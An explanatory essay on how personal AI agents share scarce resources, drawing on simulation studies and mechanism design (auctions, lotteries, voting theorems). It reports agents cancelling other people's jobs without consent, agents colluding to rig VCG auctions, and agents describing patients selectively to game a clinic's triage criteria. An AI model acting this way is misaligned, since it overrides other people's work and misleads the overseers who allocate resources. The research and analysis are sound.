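A test of whether a system rewards honesty has to cover every step from the person to the result. Kolumbus and Nisan report from related work that when learning agents bid against each other repeatedly, the second-price auction stops being incentive-compatible for their users, who can gain by giving their agents false values. In an auction where winners pay their own bids, which normally encourages low bids, users do best by telling their agents the truth. So a platform can't assume that people will be honest with their agents just because it runs an auction designed for honest bids. It has to work out, or simulate,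 what a user would gain by entering a false figure.

### What people can't or won't report

The revelation principle assumes that whoever runs the rule will use people's answers only as promised. If a shopping platform can use Ben's answer to charge him more for his next bicycle, he has a reason to understate how much he wants this one, even if honesty would be better for him in this sale.

Some rules need less information than others. If Ben buys the bicycle at a fixed price of $60, he reveals only that it is worth at least that much to him. In an auction where the price rises until one bidder is left, the winner never has to reveal their limit. Encryption can also keep bids private. In 2008, Danish farmers traded sugar-beet contracts in an auction where three computers jointly worked out the price, and none of them could read a farmer's bid. This protects people from whoever runs the auction,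 but each person's agent still has to know what they want.

Many wishes are also too complicated to report in full. To rank 10 books, a person may have to answer at least 22 questions about which of two books they prefer, even if an agent chooses the questions perfectly. If flats differ in six respects, with five possibilities for each, there are 15,625 possible combinations. Aldridge notes that agents can easily report a few weights, such as how much rent, noise and distance matter to someone, but not a full ranking.

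Weights can't express wishes that depend on each other. Ana may care about a lift only if the flat is above the second floor, but she can't say so on a form that asks only how much lifts matter. If she gives lifts a low weight, she may get a fifth-floor flat without one, and if she gives them a high weight, she may miss a ground-floor flat she would have loved. A rule can make honesty the best strategy only for wishes that the form allows people to express. Since any weight Ana submits will be inaccurate, she has to guess which one will get her the better flat, and that depends on what everyone else submits.

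## Measuring what is lost when many agents share a resource

Agents can waste a shared resource even when each knows exactly what its principal wants. In a simulation by Paliskara and colleagues, four researchers have jobs to run overnight on a shared budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies bill for. Together, the jobs need 288 million. Nadia's 40 jobs provide evidence for a launch decision on Monday. Viktor wants 10 runs for a paper, though the later ones add less than the first few. Omar has 40 routine checks. Rosa has a two-stage job that can wait until Friday.

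All the jobs start automatically. If nobody steps in, they use up the budget in a little over five hours. Nadia's, Viktor's and Omar's jobs each take 15 hours, so they all stop about a third of the way through and produce nothing. If someone cancelled the right jobs at the start, the budget would cover all 40 of Nadia's and five of Viktor's.

### Setting up a test

Before letting agents use a shared resource, a designer can measure how much people lose when each has their own agent by giving the same requests and the same resource to agents organised in different ways and comparing the results.

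| Arrangement | How it works |
|---|---|
| Solo | One agent serves one person, who owns all the jobs |
| Coordinator | One agent serves all four people |
| Talking team | Each person has an agent, and the agents can message each other |
| Silent team | Each person has an agent, but the agents can't message each other |

If the solo agent does badly, the task is probably too hard to reveal much about coordination. The gap between the coordinator and the talking team shows how much people lose by having separate agents, and the gap between the two teams shows how much the messages help.

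In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues made these comparisons in 77 scenarios from four simulated environments, with up to five models, though they used the solo agent in only two of the environments. They ran most combinations 20 times because the same agents can do well in one run and badly in the next. They plan to release 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark, MAMUBench. It won't be cheap to run, because one pass with a team of Claude Opus 5 agents that talk to each other takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

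The main score is the group's outcome as a percentage of the best possible one, but this doesn't show who benefits. For that, Paliskara and colleagues used the Jain index, which engineers devised in 1984 for shared computer systems:

(x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n × (x₁² + … + xₙ²))

Each x is the share of what one person wanted that they got. The index is 1 if everyone gets the same share, and 1/n if one of n people gets something and the rest get nothing. If Nadia gets everything she asked for, Viktor gets half and the other two get nothing, the index is 1.5² / (4 × 1.25), or 0.45. A low figure isn't necessarily the agents' fault, because the best plan for the group may be just as uneven.

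A test should also count how often agents interfere with each other. Any agent in the overnight simulation could cancel any job, much as the gym's software reportedly let any customer cancel someone else's booking.

### Coordinators against teams

With both of the Claude models that went through all four environments, the coordinator did better than the talking team every time.

| What the agents share | What the score measures | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 talking team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 talking team |
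|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A compute budget | Value of the finished jobs | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| A queue for releasing software | Value of the changes released in time | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with any patient they displaced rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| A group order or booking | Runs that honour one person's special request | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

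Silent teams did even worse with the compute budget, reaching only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. These losses look too large for ordinary self-interest to explain. Yao, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, cite a theoretical result that selfish agents lose at most a quarter of the possible value when they pay for a resource and receive shares in proportion to their payments. The talking teams lost 70% or more, though the comparison is rough because the overnight budget works differently.

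One reason is that many agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four took some action during the night, but only 10% of those in teams of sixteen did. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams also started later and spent more of the budget on jobs that never finished. Paliskara and colleagues think no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs should come first.

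GPT and Qwen agents were too ready to act. They often stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent, on average between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did this 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario where it didn't, so a designer who looked only at the group's score might choose agents that interfere with other people's jobs.

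In the software queue, four programmers each want a change included in a release, but every change has to pass tests on shared machines first. In the hardest scenario, the changes need 130 minutes on a single machine and the release closes after 105, so at least one change has to wait. When two changes got through, the coordinators put the more valuable one first at least 97% of the time, while the teams did so at most 49% of the time, no better than chance.

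At the clinic, the gap was wider when facts about a patient were split between calls to different agents. In one case, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin rings to move next week's blood test. His daughter rings about her inhaler and mentions to a different agent that he has just started an antibiotic, which means he needs the test today. When facts were split like this, GPT-5.6-sol's talking team succeeded with 57% of urgent patients, compared with 93% for its coordinator. When each patient explained everything in one call, the figures were 93% and 97%.

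Missing information doesn't explain all the failures. In 80% of the Opus 5 team's failures on patients with scattered facts, some agent had every relevant fact by the end of the morning. The team succeeded 69.5% of the time when its agents could message each other, and 81% of the time when they couldn't but could still read the shared patient notes.

In the group-order scenarios, agents often placed an order or booking before reading a message that should have shaped it. In one scenario, four colleagues share a $92 budget for food. Darius, who has coeliac disease, has left a note asking the others not to spend the budget on the special gluten-free menu for him, because two plain side dishes will do. An order that follows the note costs $91.90. In nearly every run of these scenarios that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed it. But that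 agent had read the request before acting only 47% to 67% of the time, depending on the model.

### Remedies

Some fixes made the teams outperform the coordinator. At the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to give an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day appointment, to act on information about a patient even if it came from someone else, and to book before ending the call. The teams' success rate rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5. The coordinators didn't get these instructions and might also have improved with them.

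For the compute budget, the researchers added a team lead, an extra agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. Every version of the lead improved on the leaderless team at every team size. Leads told to rank jobs strictly by value per token also beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight. However, the researchers had told every lead to put the budget where it did the most good per token and not to aim for equal shares, which is close to how they scored the results. They told the coordinator only to do its best for everyone. They also discarded 121 of the 200 four-person runs with Sonnet 5 and one version of this lead because of errors at the model provider.

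Adding a lead without any guidance lowered Opus 5's score in the hardest software scenario from 65% to 38%. Telling every agent the release manager's order of priority produced a score of 97%, compared with 79% for the coordinator. With Sonnet 5, the priority order alone raised the team's score from 55% to 67%, and the score reached 95% when the agent with the lowest-priority change was also told to drop out at once. Each result with the priority order comes from five or fewer runs.

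With the group orders, written house rules helped somewhat. Opus 5's team honoured the special request in 58% of runs, up from 44%, and Sonnet 5's in 61%, up from 37%. Paliskara and colleagues also tried a stricter fix on runs that had failed, making the ordering system refuse any order from an agent with unread messages. With this check, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs and 62% of Sonnet 5's then succeeded. Simply repeating failed runs produced success in 46% and 30%, so only the difference is due to the check. Letting only a lead place the order did no better than repeating the run.

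How many chances agents get to talk before they act also matters. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses an old computer science puzzle in which five diners share five forks and each needs two to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, nobody can eat. Five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash got stuck in 90% of runs, compared with 13% for agents that moved at random. One round of messages before each move barely helped, but with three rounds the copies never got stuck in 20 runs. A fixed rule, under which odd-numbered diners reach for the left fork first and even-numbered diners for the right, worked just as well without messages.

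### Who decided what the jobs were worth

How much waste a score of 30% represents depends on a judgment about whose work matters. Paliskara and colleagues assigned points to every job and multiplied them by a weight for its owner's priority. They conveyed that priority to the agents only through the reasons each person gave. Before weighting, Nadia's 40 jobs are worth 16 points in total and Rosa's two stages are worth 24. Rosa's work also earns more points per million tokens, 0.27 compared with 0.22. So Nadia's jobs can come first only if she has a larger weight than Rosa.

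Most people would probably agree with that, since Rosa says she can wait. But it's still a decision about how much each person's wishes count, and personal agents were supposed to make such decisions unnecessary. We have to choose an aggregation before we can measure how badly the agents did without one.

To check whether the exact values mattered, Paliskara and colleagues rescored the runs with 1,000 random sets of values that kept the same order of priority. With the original values, Sonnet 5's coordinator beat its talking team in 20 of the 25 compute scenarios. With the random sets, it usually won in 19 to 22 scenarios. So the result doesn't depend much on the exact values, but it could still depend on their order of priority.

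A designer can deal with this by publishing what each person got alongside the total, and by repeating the scoring with different people first. Some failures can be identified without weighing one person's interests against another's. If the budget runs out before any job is finished, for example, all four researchers would have been at least as well off under any other plan.

### What a coordinator has to know

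A coordinator can compare everyone's requests only if people are willing to show them to it. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when they aren't. Five agents, each with one person's private calendar, had to arrange five meetings of three people each. Moving an existing appointment carried a penalty that only its owner's agent could see. The researchers used a program with access to every calendar to find the schedule with the lowest total penalty. They also estimated how much the agents learned about each other's calendars.

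When moving some appointments carried a larger penalty than moving others, the agents arranged between 77% and 84% of the meetings, depending on the model. Sending more messages didn't reliably improve the schedule. GPT-5.4 Mini gave away relatively little about its users' calendars, but those users had the highest unnecessary penalty, 1.49 points per game. Llama 4 Maverick gave away even less, yet its users had the lowest unnecessary penalty, 0.24 points, at least for the meetings it arranged. So keeping a calendar private doesn't always make the schedule much worse.

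In one of the simpler procedures that Zou and colleagues used for comparison, every agent tells the organiser how inconvenient each time slot would be for its user. This leads to schedules that cause little inconvenience, but the organiser learns almost everything about when people are busy. People who share a calendar with close colleagues may not mind that, but strangers who want the same restaurant table probably would.

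### When agents all make the same choice

Similar agents can also cause trouble by doing the same thing at the same time. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests.

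In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started together chose the same name for their copy of a project. The company expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models. But it still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* shows the loss this similarity can cause. Nine agents each have one job left and one last chance to submit it. Server A can finish six jobs and server B can finish two.

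jobs finished = min(requests to A, 6) + min(requests to B, 2)

The nine agents could finish eight jobs between them. Server A had been down, and all the agents saw the same correct evidence that it was working again. With four of the five models, nearly every agent then chose A, so they finished about six jobs and left server B idle. An agent at A had a two-in-three chance of finishing its job and would have been certain to finish it by switching to B, so selfishness doesn't explain the crowding.

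If all nine agents get identical information and can't see each other's choices, each is equally likely to choose A. Their best strategy is then to choose A about 74% of the time, which would finish 7.4 jobs on average. To do better, they need something that distinguishes them from each other.

The researchers also gave each agent a number without explaining what it was for. When each agent got a different number, groups of GPT-6.1 Sol agents finished 7.25 jobs on average, up from 6, and groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents also finished 7.25, up from about 5. When all nine Sol agents got the same number, the average fell to 5.12, because whole groups sometimes moved to the smaller server together. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna hardly responded to the numbers alone. Haiku did finish 7.46 jobs on average when it was also given what was in effect a lottery, a rule that sent low numbers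 to B and the rest to A.

A designer can work out in advance whether this kind of crowding will matter. If the nine agents had two rounds left instead of one, they could all choose A, finish six jobs in the first round and the other three in the second, and lose nothing.

### When smarter agents do worse

Whether better agents help may depend on how scarce the resource is. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, simulated seven agents, such as electric cars looking for a charging point, that repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for one to six of them. If too many try at once, the system overloads.

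The simplest agents decide at random whether to try to use the resource. If it has room for two of seven agents, each tries with a probability of 2/7. More sophisticated agents use small language models to predict demand, and some also learn from their results. The most elaborate form groups with agents that behave similarly.

When the system had room for fewer than about half the agents, the coin-tossers overloaded it least often. When there was more room, the sophisticated agents did better and almost never overloaded it. Johnson concludes that seven cars sharing two charging points should run identical cheap software, while seven cars sharing five would benefit from varied models that learn.

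The contrast was greatest when there was room for only one agent. The most elaborate agents then overloaded the system in 91.5% of rounds, whereas seven coin-tossers would do so in about 26%. Some of the coin-tossers' advantage comes from better information. Their coin already has the right odds for the available room, while the other agents don't know how much room there is or how many others want it.

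Johnson also found that some agents won 84% of rounds while the system was failing. An agent in this game can win by holding back in a round that overloads. Since 91.5% of rounds overloaded, at least 75 of those 84 percentage points must have come from holding back, so the high win rate is not evidence that a few agents were grabbing the resource for themselves.

Johnson's language models were tiny by current standards, though cars and other devices may well run small ones. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran a similar game with commercial models and told them both the capacity and the number of players. The larger models overloaded the system 72.5% of the time and the smaller ones 53.8%. Players choosing by coin toss would have overloaded it between 26% and 31% of the time. The results suggest that knowing the capacity isn't enough to prevent overloads. They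 are only weak evidence that larger size itself made overloads more frequent, because each game had only three or four players and the conditions for large and small models weren't fully matched.

### From simulations to real use

None of these experiments can show how often real agents come into conflict, because the researchers made the resources scarce on purpose. *Worse Together* may overstate a coordinator's advantage in some settings. For instance, Paliskara and colleagues kept only clinic scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed about 80% of the time. They also used AI models to judge whether agents had consented to a takeover or made things up about people, without checking those judgments against human ones.

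Real groups have some advantages over simulated ones. The people ordering dinner had told their agents not to wait for them, but many real users could answer a quick question. Colleagues who share a budget every night could also take turns, which the simulated researchers couldn't do because they had only one night.

Other conditions are likely to be worse outside the laboratory. The teams in *Worse Together* consisted of copies of one model, and nobody had told them to take as much as possible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents that hold back to protect a shared resource quickly lose out to those that don't. A designer should therefore add a few greedy agents to the test and check whether those that hold back still get anything.

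The simulated users were also honest. Rosa said Friday would be fine, so a good coordinator would have used the budget for somebody else's jobs. With real people, the designer would have to repeat the test over many nights, because Rosa could learn from losing her place and start calling her job urgent too.

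## Choosing a rule for dividing what many agents want

If the overnight budget went to whoever asked first, Rosa would gain nothing by calling her job urgent, but her agent would learn to ask faster. So anyone choosing a rule has to consider both who ought to get the resource and how loyal agents will respond to the rule.

An *allocation rule* determines who gets what when agents want more than there is. Most rules give each person a score and serve the highest scores first. The score may be based on arrival time, a random number, urgency or a sum of money. Anything that doesn't affect the score makes no difference to the result.

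Every allocation rule is therefore also an aggregation rule, because it weighs people against each other. At the clinic, an evening slot is worth $90 to Ana, $60 to Ben and $40 to Chloe. The clinic's rule, "longest wait first", gives the two slots to Ben and Chloe, which puts Chloe's $40 ahead of Ana's $90. Defending that result by total benefit would require counting a dollar for Chloe as at least 2.25 times a dollar for Ana. The rule weighs patients against each other even though whoever wrote it probably never thought of it that way.

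A rule also needs to cover the people who lose. In one version of the two-server experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, a rule sent some agents to the smaller server and left the others free to choose. With GPT-6 Luna, the free agents also sent 47 of their 87 requests to the smaller server, leaving room unused on the larger one. Rules helped only when they fixed every agent's choice. The clinic's rule should likewise specify what Chloe's agent does next, such as joining a list for cancellations. Otherwise the agent may keep asking for a slot every second.

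### First come, first served

This rule counts speed. It favours people with fast agents, and people who happen to know when new slots appear.

Businesses were exploiting first-come, first-served booking long before personal agents existed. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) describes scalpers who use software to book free appointments and then sell them. People paid up to $500 for an appointment at the German consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai. Scalpers in China sold hospital registration tickets for up to 50 times their face value. Checking people's identity at the appointment didn't stop this, because a scalper could book under an invented name, find a customer, then cancel and immediately rebook in the customer's name.

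If everyone has an agent that can watch a booking page all night, nobody needs a scalper, but the agents still race each other for slots. Suppose each agent can spend money on speed, the two that spend the most get the slots, and no agent gets its money back. Chloe's agent would never spend more than $40. Ana's agent can therefore guarantee her a slot by spending just over $40, which leaves her $50 ahead, and Ben's can do the same and leave him $20 ahead. In equilibrium, those are also their average gains, and Chloe's is zero. Together the three gain $70, although the slots could have been worth $150. The other $80 is spent on speed or lost when Chloe wins a slot worth more to someone else.

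Agents can start such a race even where no rule rewards speed. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents bought meals from restaurants' agents. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. (The models dated from 2025, and newer ones may be more patient.)

### Treating requests as simultaneous

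Stock exchanges have the same problem on a much larger scale. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) describes a privately built $300 million cable that shortened the round trip for messages between Chicago and New York by about three thousandths of a second.

Suppose a trader is offering shares at $10.00 when public news raises their value to $10.05. Everyone sees the news at once, but the first person to reach the exchange can buy at the old price and gain five cents a share, while the second gets nothing. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) blame this on the design of the exchange, which handles orders one at a time in the order they arrive. Under this design, being slightly faster than everyone else will be worth money, however fast everyone already is.

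They propose *frequent batch auctions*, which work as follows.

1. The exchange collects sealed orders for a fixed interval, such as one second.
2. It then lines up the buyers from the highest price down and the sellers from the lowest price up, and finds the price at which supply meets demand.
3. Everyone who trades pays or receives that one price. The others can try again in the next batch.

Orders placed within the same second count as simultaneous. If ten traders want the shares at the old price of $10.00, they have to bid against each other, which pushes the price towards $10.05. A trader who is a thousandth of a second faster than the rest benefits only when the news arrives in the last thousandth of that second. This happens 0.1% of the time, so few people would build a $300 million cable to gain that lead.

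Batching makes speed nearly worthless, but the exchange still has to choose between the orders in a batch, and it does this by price. Hakimov and colleagues propose batching applications for appointments too, but choosing between them by lottery. The office might collect applications for a day and draw names in the evening. Cancelled slots would go into the next day's draw, so a scalper couldn't transfer a slot to a customer by cancelling it. He could enter the customer's name in the draw, but this would give the customer no better chance than applying directly.

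In their laboratory experiments, scalpers kept entering the market and made a profit under first come, first served when demand was high. With the daily draw, fewer than 20% of them entered in the final round, and they made no profit. In theory, a scalper could still threaten to flood the draw with false names unless somebody pays him. A small deposit for each application would make that threat too expensive to carry out.

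### Lotteries

A lottery gives every entry the same chance, so if each person can enter only once, Ana, Ben and Chloe each have a two-in-three chance of a slot. The total value to the winners averages two-thirds of $190, or about $127. Chloe does better than under any rule that favours the people who value a slot most, and Ana does worse.

The obvious way to exploit a lottery is to enter more than once, so the clinic has to check identities. If Ana's agent enters under five names and the clinic draws two of the seven entries, her chance of getting at least one slot rises from 67% to 95%, while Ben's and Chloe's each fall to 29%. Nearly half the time, Ana gets both slots, though she can use only one.

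A lottery can produce worse results when agents make entering effortless, even if every agent is honest and follows the rules. At present, the nuisance of applying puts off many people who hardly care about the result. Suppose 20 more people would get $5 of benefit from an evening slot, and their agents all enter because it takes no effort. The average total then falls from $127 to about $25. Limiting how many draws each person can enter in a month would discourage some of these entries, because an agent would have to save them for the slots its principal most wants.

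When the slots differ, a lottery can set the order in which people choose. Each agent submits a ranked list, and at each person's turn the clinic gives them the free slot they ranked highest. Ana has no reason to misstate her ranking, since it affects only which of the remaining slots she gets. Hakimov and colleagues add that people who have waited through several draws could receive extra chances.

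A plain waiting list ranks people only by how long they have waited, and people exploit it by joining before they need anything. In Stockholm, where the wait for a rented flat has reached 20 years, parents put newborn children on the list.

### Priority by stated need

The most natural rule for a clinic may be to serve the people who need it most, but the clinic knows only what agents report. If agents give up nothing by calling a case urgent, they will all eventually do it, and the clinic will in practice choose between patients by whatever it uses to break ties.

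An agent that has read the clinic's criteria can exploit this without lying, by mentioning every symptom that earns points and leaving out everything reassuring. People lose out when their agents describe them badly or never learn the decisive fact, as sometimes happened in the clinic that Paliskara and colleagues simulated.

Checking claims helps, but it needs to be backed by a serious penalty. Suppose Ben can get a slot worth $60 to him by falsely claiming to be urgent, and the clinic checks one claim in ten and takes the slot back from anyone who lied. Ben still gains $54 on average by lying. To deter him, the clinic would need to add a penalty he considers worse than losing $540, such as a long ban on evening bookings.

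Someone must also first decide what counts as need. Ben's knee may hurt more than Chloe's, but Chloe would lose a day's pay by coming during working hours. A doctor can assess the knee but has no medical basis for deciding how much pain is as bad as losing a day's pay.

### Auctions and the price of getting in someone's way

An auction counts money. It makes exaggeration expensive, and a carefully designed one makes honesty each person's best choice.

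The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction*, or VCG, takes its name from three economists who developed the idea between 1961 and 1973. It extends the second-price auction to cases with several items, or with any other set of possible outcomes. Everyone states what each outcome is worth to them, and the auction picks the outcome with the highest stated total. Each person then pays for the loss that their presence causes the others:

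payment = (best total the others could have had without this person) − (total the others get now)

With honest bids at the clinic, the slots go to Ana and Ben, for the best possible total of $150.

| | Best total for the others without this person | What the others get now | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $100 (Ben and Chloe) | $60 (Ben) | $40 |
| Ben | $130 (Ana and Chloe) | $90 (Ana) | $40 |
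| Chloe | $150 (Ana and Ben) | $150 (Ana and Ben) | $0 |

Ana and Ben each pay $40 because, if either were absent, Chloe would get a slot, which she values at $40. Ana gains $50 and Ben gains $20, the same as their average gains in the race for speed, but the clinic now receives the $80 that was wasted in the race.

To see why honesty is best, write out what Ana gains:

gain = (what the outcome is really worth to Ana + what the others get) − (best total the others could have had without her)

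Ana can't change the last term by what she says, because it is calculated as if she weren't taking part. So she wants the first bracket to be as large as possible. The auction picks the outcome that maximises her *stated* value plus the others' stated values. If she states her real value, the auction maximises what she would maximise herself. This holds whatever the others say, so her agent doesn't need to guess whether Ben's agent is honest.

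Trying a few lies confirms this. If Ana bids $1,000, she still pays $40. If she bids $35, she loses the slot and the $50 gain it would have brought her. If Chloe bids $61, she takes Ben's slot but pays $60 for something worth $40 to her.

Auctions in which winners pay their own bids lack this property. If Ben's agent bids too low in one, Chloe gets his slot. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) analyses such auctions between AI agents competing to answer users' requests. It finds that when the agents are closely matched, the auctions lose much less value than in the theoretical worst case.

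### Do AI agents bid honestly?

An AI agent may not be honest even under a rule that rewards honesty. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 VCG-style auctions with each of two models. One model bid its exact value every time, while the other did so in only 3.3% of trials, though its bids were close enough that the right bidder always won. They also point out that the two main agent protocols, MCP and A2A, specify how agents send messages but not what strategy they use. Platform operators who want honest bidding therefore have to arrange it separately.

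How the platform presents the auction can greatly affect how accurately agents bid. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), Zhu, Shah and Parkes gave three AI bidders private values between $0 and $49. In a sealed second-price auction, the four models tested bid too little by $0.50 to $5.30 on average. When the price rose instead, and each agent decided only whether to stay in or leave, the average error fell to between $0.10 and $1.20, although the same rule set who won and what they paid. At the clinic, the price would rise until Chloe's agent left at $40, and Ana and Ben would each pay that.

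Explaining why honesty was safe also improved the models' choices, but prompting the models to think about their opponents made their choices worse overall. The researchers chose older models because those still made mistakes. More capable models already bid close to their true values.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) raises a deeper objection. The proof assumes that each bidder has fixed preferences, but a language model may report different preferences when its prompt is reworded. For a personal agent, this is mainly a failure to represent its principal. The slot is worth $90 to Ana however she phrases her request. If her agent bids $90 for one phrasing and $35 for another, she sometimes loses a slot she should have won, but she still has no reason to mislead the agent about what the slot is worth to her.

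Agents that act together are a more serious problem. Ana's and Ben's agents could pay Chloe's agent $10 to stay out of the auction. Both slots would then cost nothing, and all three people would be better off at the clinic's expense.

Collusion and false names can do similar damage. Suppose Ben and Chloe are bidding against Dan, who needs both slots for himself and his son and would pay $120 for the pair. Honest bids of $60 and $40 would lose to him. If Ben's and Chloe's agents each claim $120, they win, and each pays nothing, because the other's bid alone would have matched Dan's. Somebody who wanted both slots could do the same thing with two accounts. VCG protects against one bidder's lie, but personal agents can easily message each other to coordinate their bids.

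### When money misstates what is at stake

Suppose Chloe needs the appointment most, because her illness will get worse if she puts it off, but she is poor and can spare only $40. Her bid is honest, but it reflects how much money she has as well as how much she needs the appointment. If a dollar matters four times as much to her as to Ana or Ben, the best result changes.

| Who gets the slots | Total in dollars | Total if Chloe's dollars count four times |
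|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben (auction) | $150 | 150 |
| Any two (lottery) | $127 on average | 207 on average |
| Ana and Chloe | $130 | 250 |

The lottery now does better than the auction, even though need plays no part in it. It overtakes the auction when Chloe's dollars count a little less than twice as much as the others'. Giving her Ben's slot is already an improvement once her dollars count more than one and a half times as much.

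The clinic could try to make up for this by sharing the $80 among all three patients, about $27 each. But then Chloe would have a reason to bid $59, which would raise Ana's and Ben's payments to $59 each and her own share to about $39. To keep the patients bidding honestly, the clinic would have to give the money to people whose bids couldn't affect the amount.

An auction can use credits instead of real money. In *SCARCE* (2026), coding agents with separate deadlines bid for time on one shared machine, using credits they received at the start. Credits remove the advantage of being rich, but someone has to decide how many each person gets, and even giving everyone the same number is a judgment about how much each person should count.

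### Voting

Voting counts how many people prefer one option to another and ignores how much they care. If 51 neighbours slightly want to hold a noisy street party and the other 49 would be miserable, a majority vote still approves it.

One remedy is to give people votes in proportion to their stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a proof that, with two options, this weighting produces the highest total benefit. But someone still has to measure the stakes, and a loyal agent will say that its user's stake is large.

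Voting suits decisions that everyone has to share, such as the heating in the flat where Ana wants 18°C, Ben 20 and Chloe 25. If the flat uses the average of what people ask for, Chloe can ask for 37 and get the 25 she wants. If it uses the median, the temperature stays at 20 however high her request. She could change it only by asking for less than 20, which would make her colder. Ana and Ben can't gain by misstating their preferences either, so under the median each flatmate does best by asking for the temperature they want.

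The median works because these wishes are *single-peaked*, meaning that each person has a favourite point on a line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of people, the median then beats every other option in a majority vote.

Voting works badly for dividing things among people who each want more for themselves. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe vote on how to share 12 hours on a machine. A split of 6, 6 and 0 loses to 7, 0 and 5, which Ana and Chloe both prefer. The second split loses to 0, 5 and 7, which Ben and Chloe prefer, and the third loses to the first, which Ana and Ben prefer. An agent that controls when the voting stops can therefore choose who gets nothing.

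### The theorems of Arrow, Gibbard and Satterthwaite

When a group decides by majority vote, every option can lose to another. Suppose three friends are choosing between the seaside, the lake and the mountains. Ana ranks them seaside, lake, mountains; Ben ranks them lake, mountains, seaside; and Chloe ranks them mountains, seaside, lake. Two of the three prefer the seaside to the lake, two prefer the lake to the mountains, and two prefer the mountains to the seaside. If Chloe's agent sets the agenda, it can put the seaside against the lake first. The seaside will win that vote and then lose to the mountains, Chloe's favourite.

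Arrow's theorem shows that this isn't just a defect of majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, it concerns rules that turn individual rankings into a ranking for the group. If there are at least three options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a consistent ranking, without circles.
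- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (of the bargaining theorem) separately proved the second theorem, which is about honesty. If a rule picks exactly one winner from people's rankings, accepts every possible combination of rankings, and allows at least three options to win, then either one person dictates the winner or somebody can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking.

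For example, suppose the friends add a city break and give three points to a first choice, two to a second and one to a third.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Seaside | Lake | Mountains |
| Second | Lake | Seaside | Lake |
| Third | Mountains | City | Seaside |
| Last | City | Mountains | City |

The lake wins with seven points to the seaside's six. If Ana moves the lake to the bottom of her list and leaves the rest in order, the lake drops to five points and the seaside wins. She ranks the seaside above the lake in both lists, so the group's order of the two has changed even though no individual's has. This breaks Arrow's fourth condition and gives Ana a reason to lie about her ranking.

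Voting tactically requires knowing how others will vote and working out the best response, so people often don't do it. Under some voting systems, the calculation is extremely hard in large elections, which offers some protection against tactical voting. But a personal agent could easily do the calculation for a vote among three friends, and it might learn the other friends' rankings by chatting to their agents. So tactical voting may become more common in small groups when agents cast the votes.

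Whether the theorems apply depends on the decision.

| Setting | Do the theorems apply? |
|---|---|
| Agents choose one of several holidays, projects or shared rules, and people might rank them in any order | Yes, both |
| Agents choose between two options | No. A majority vote is honest and consistent |
| Flatmates choose a temperature | No, because their wishes are single-peaked. The median works |
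| Patients bid money for slots | No, because the rule uses amounts as well as rankings, and everyone prefers to pay less. VCG makes honesty best |
| Selfish people divide different slots without money | Not as stated, because nobody prefers a worse slot. Choosing in a random order keeps people honest, but majority votes can still go in circles |

The theorems therefore don't apply to many dealings between personal agents, because those dealings involve payments or private shares. *Social Choice*, by Bossert and Weymark, surveys 25 years in which research shifted towards such economic cases. The theorems matter most when agents decide something that will bind everyone, including which allocation rule to use.

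### Comparing one person's need with another's

Arrow let his rules use only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. But a rule that doesn't compare people's utilities can leave out something most people would consider important. Suppose Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and someone proposes taking a little from Peter to give to Paul. Paul is for it and Peter is against it. Their preferences would be the same if Paul were rich and Peter poor, so someone who knew only those preferences couldn't tell the two cases apart.

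The economist Amartya Sen showed how to allow richer comparisons between people, and different rules need different ones. To find the highest total, the clinic has to know whether Chloe would gain more from a slot than Ben. To help the worst-off person first, it has to know whether Chloe would be worse off than Ben if neither had one. Both answers may favour Chloe, but they can differ, because someone who is gravely ill may gain little from an evening appointment. When they differ, the clinic also has to decide which comparison matters.

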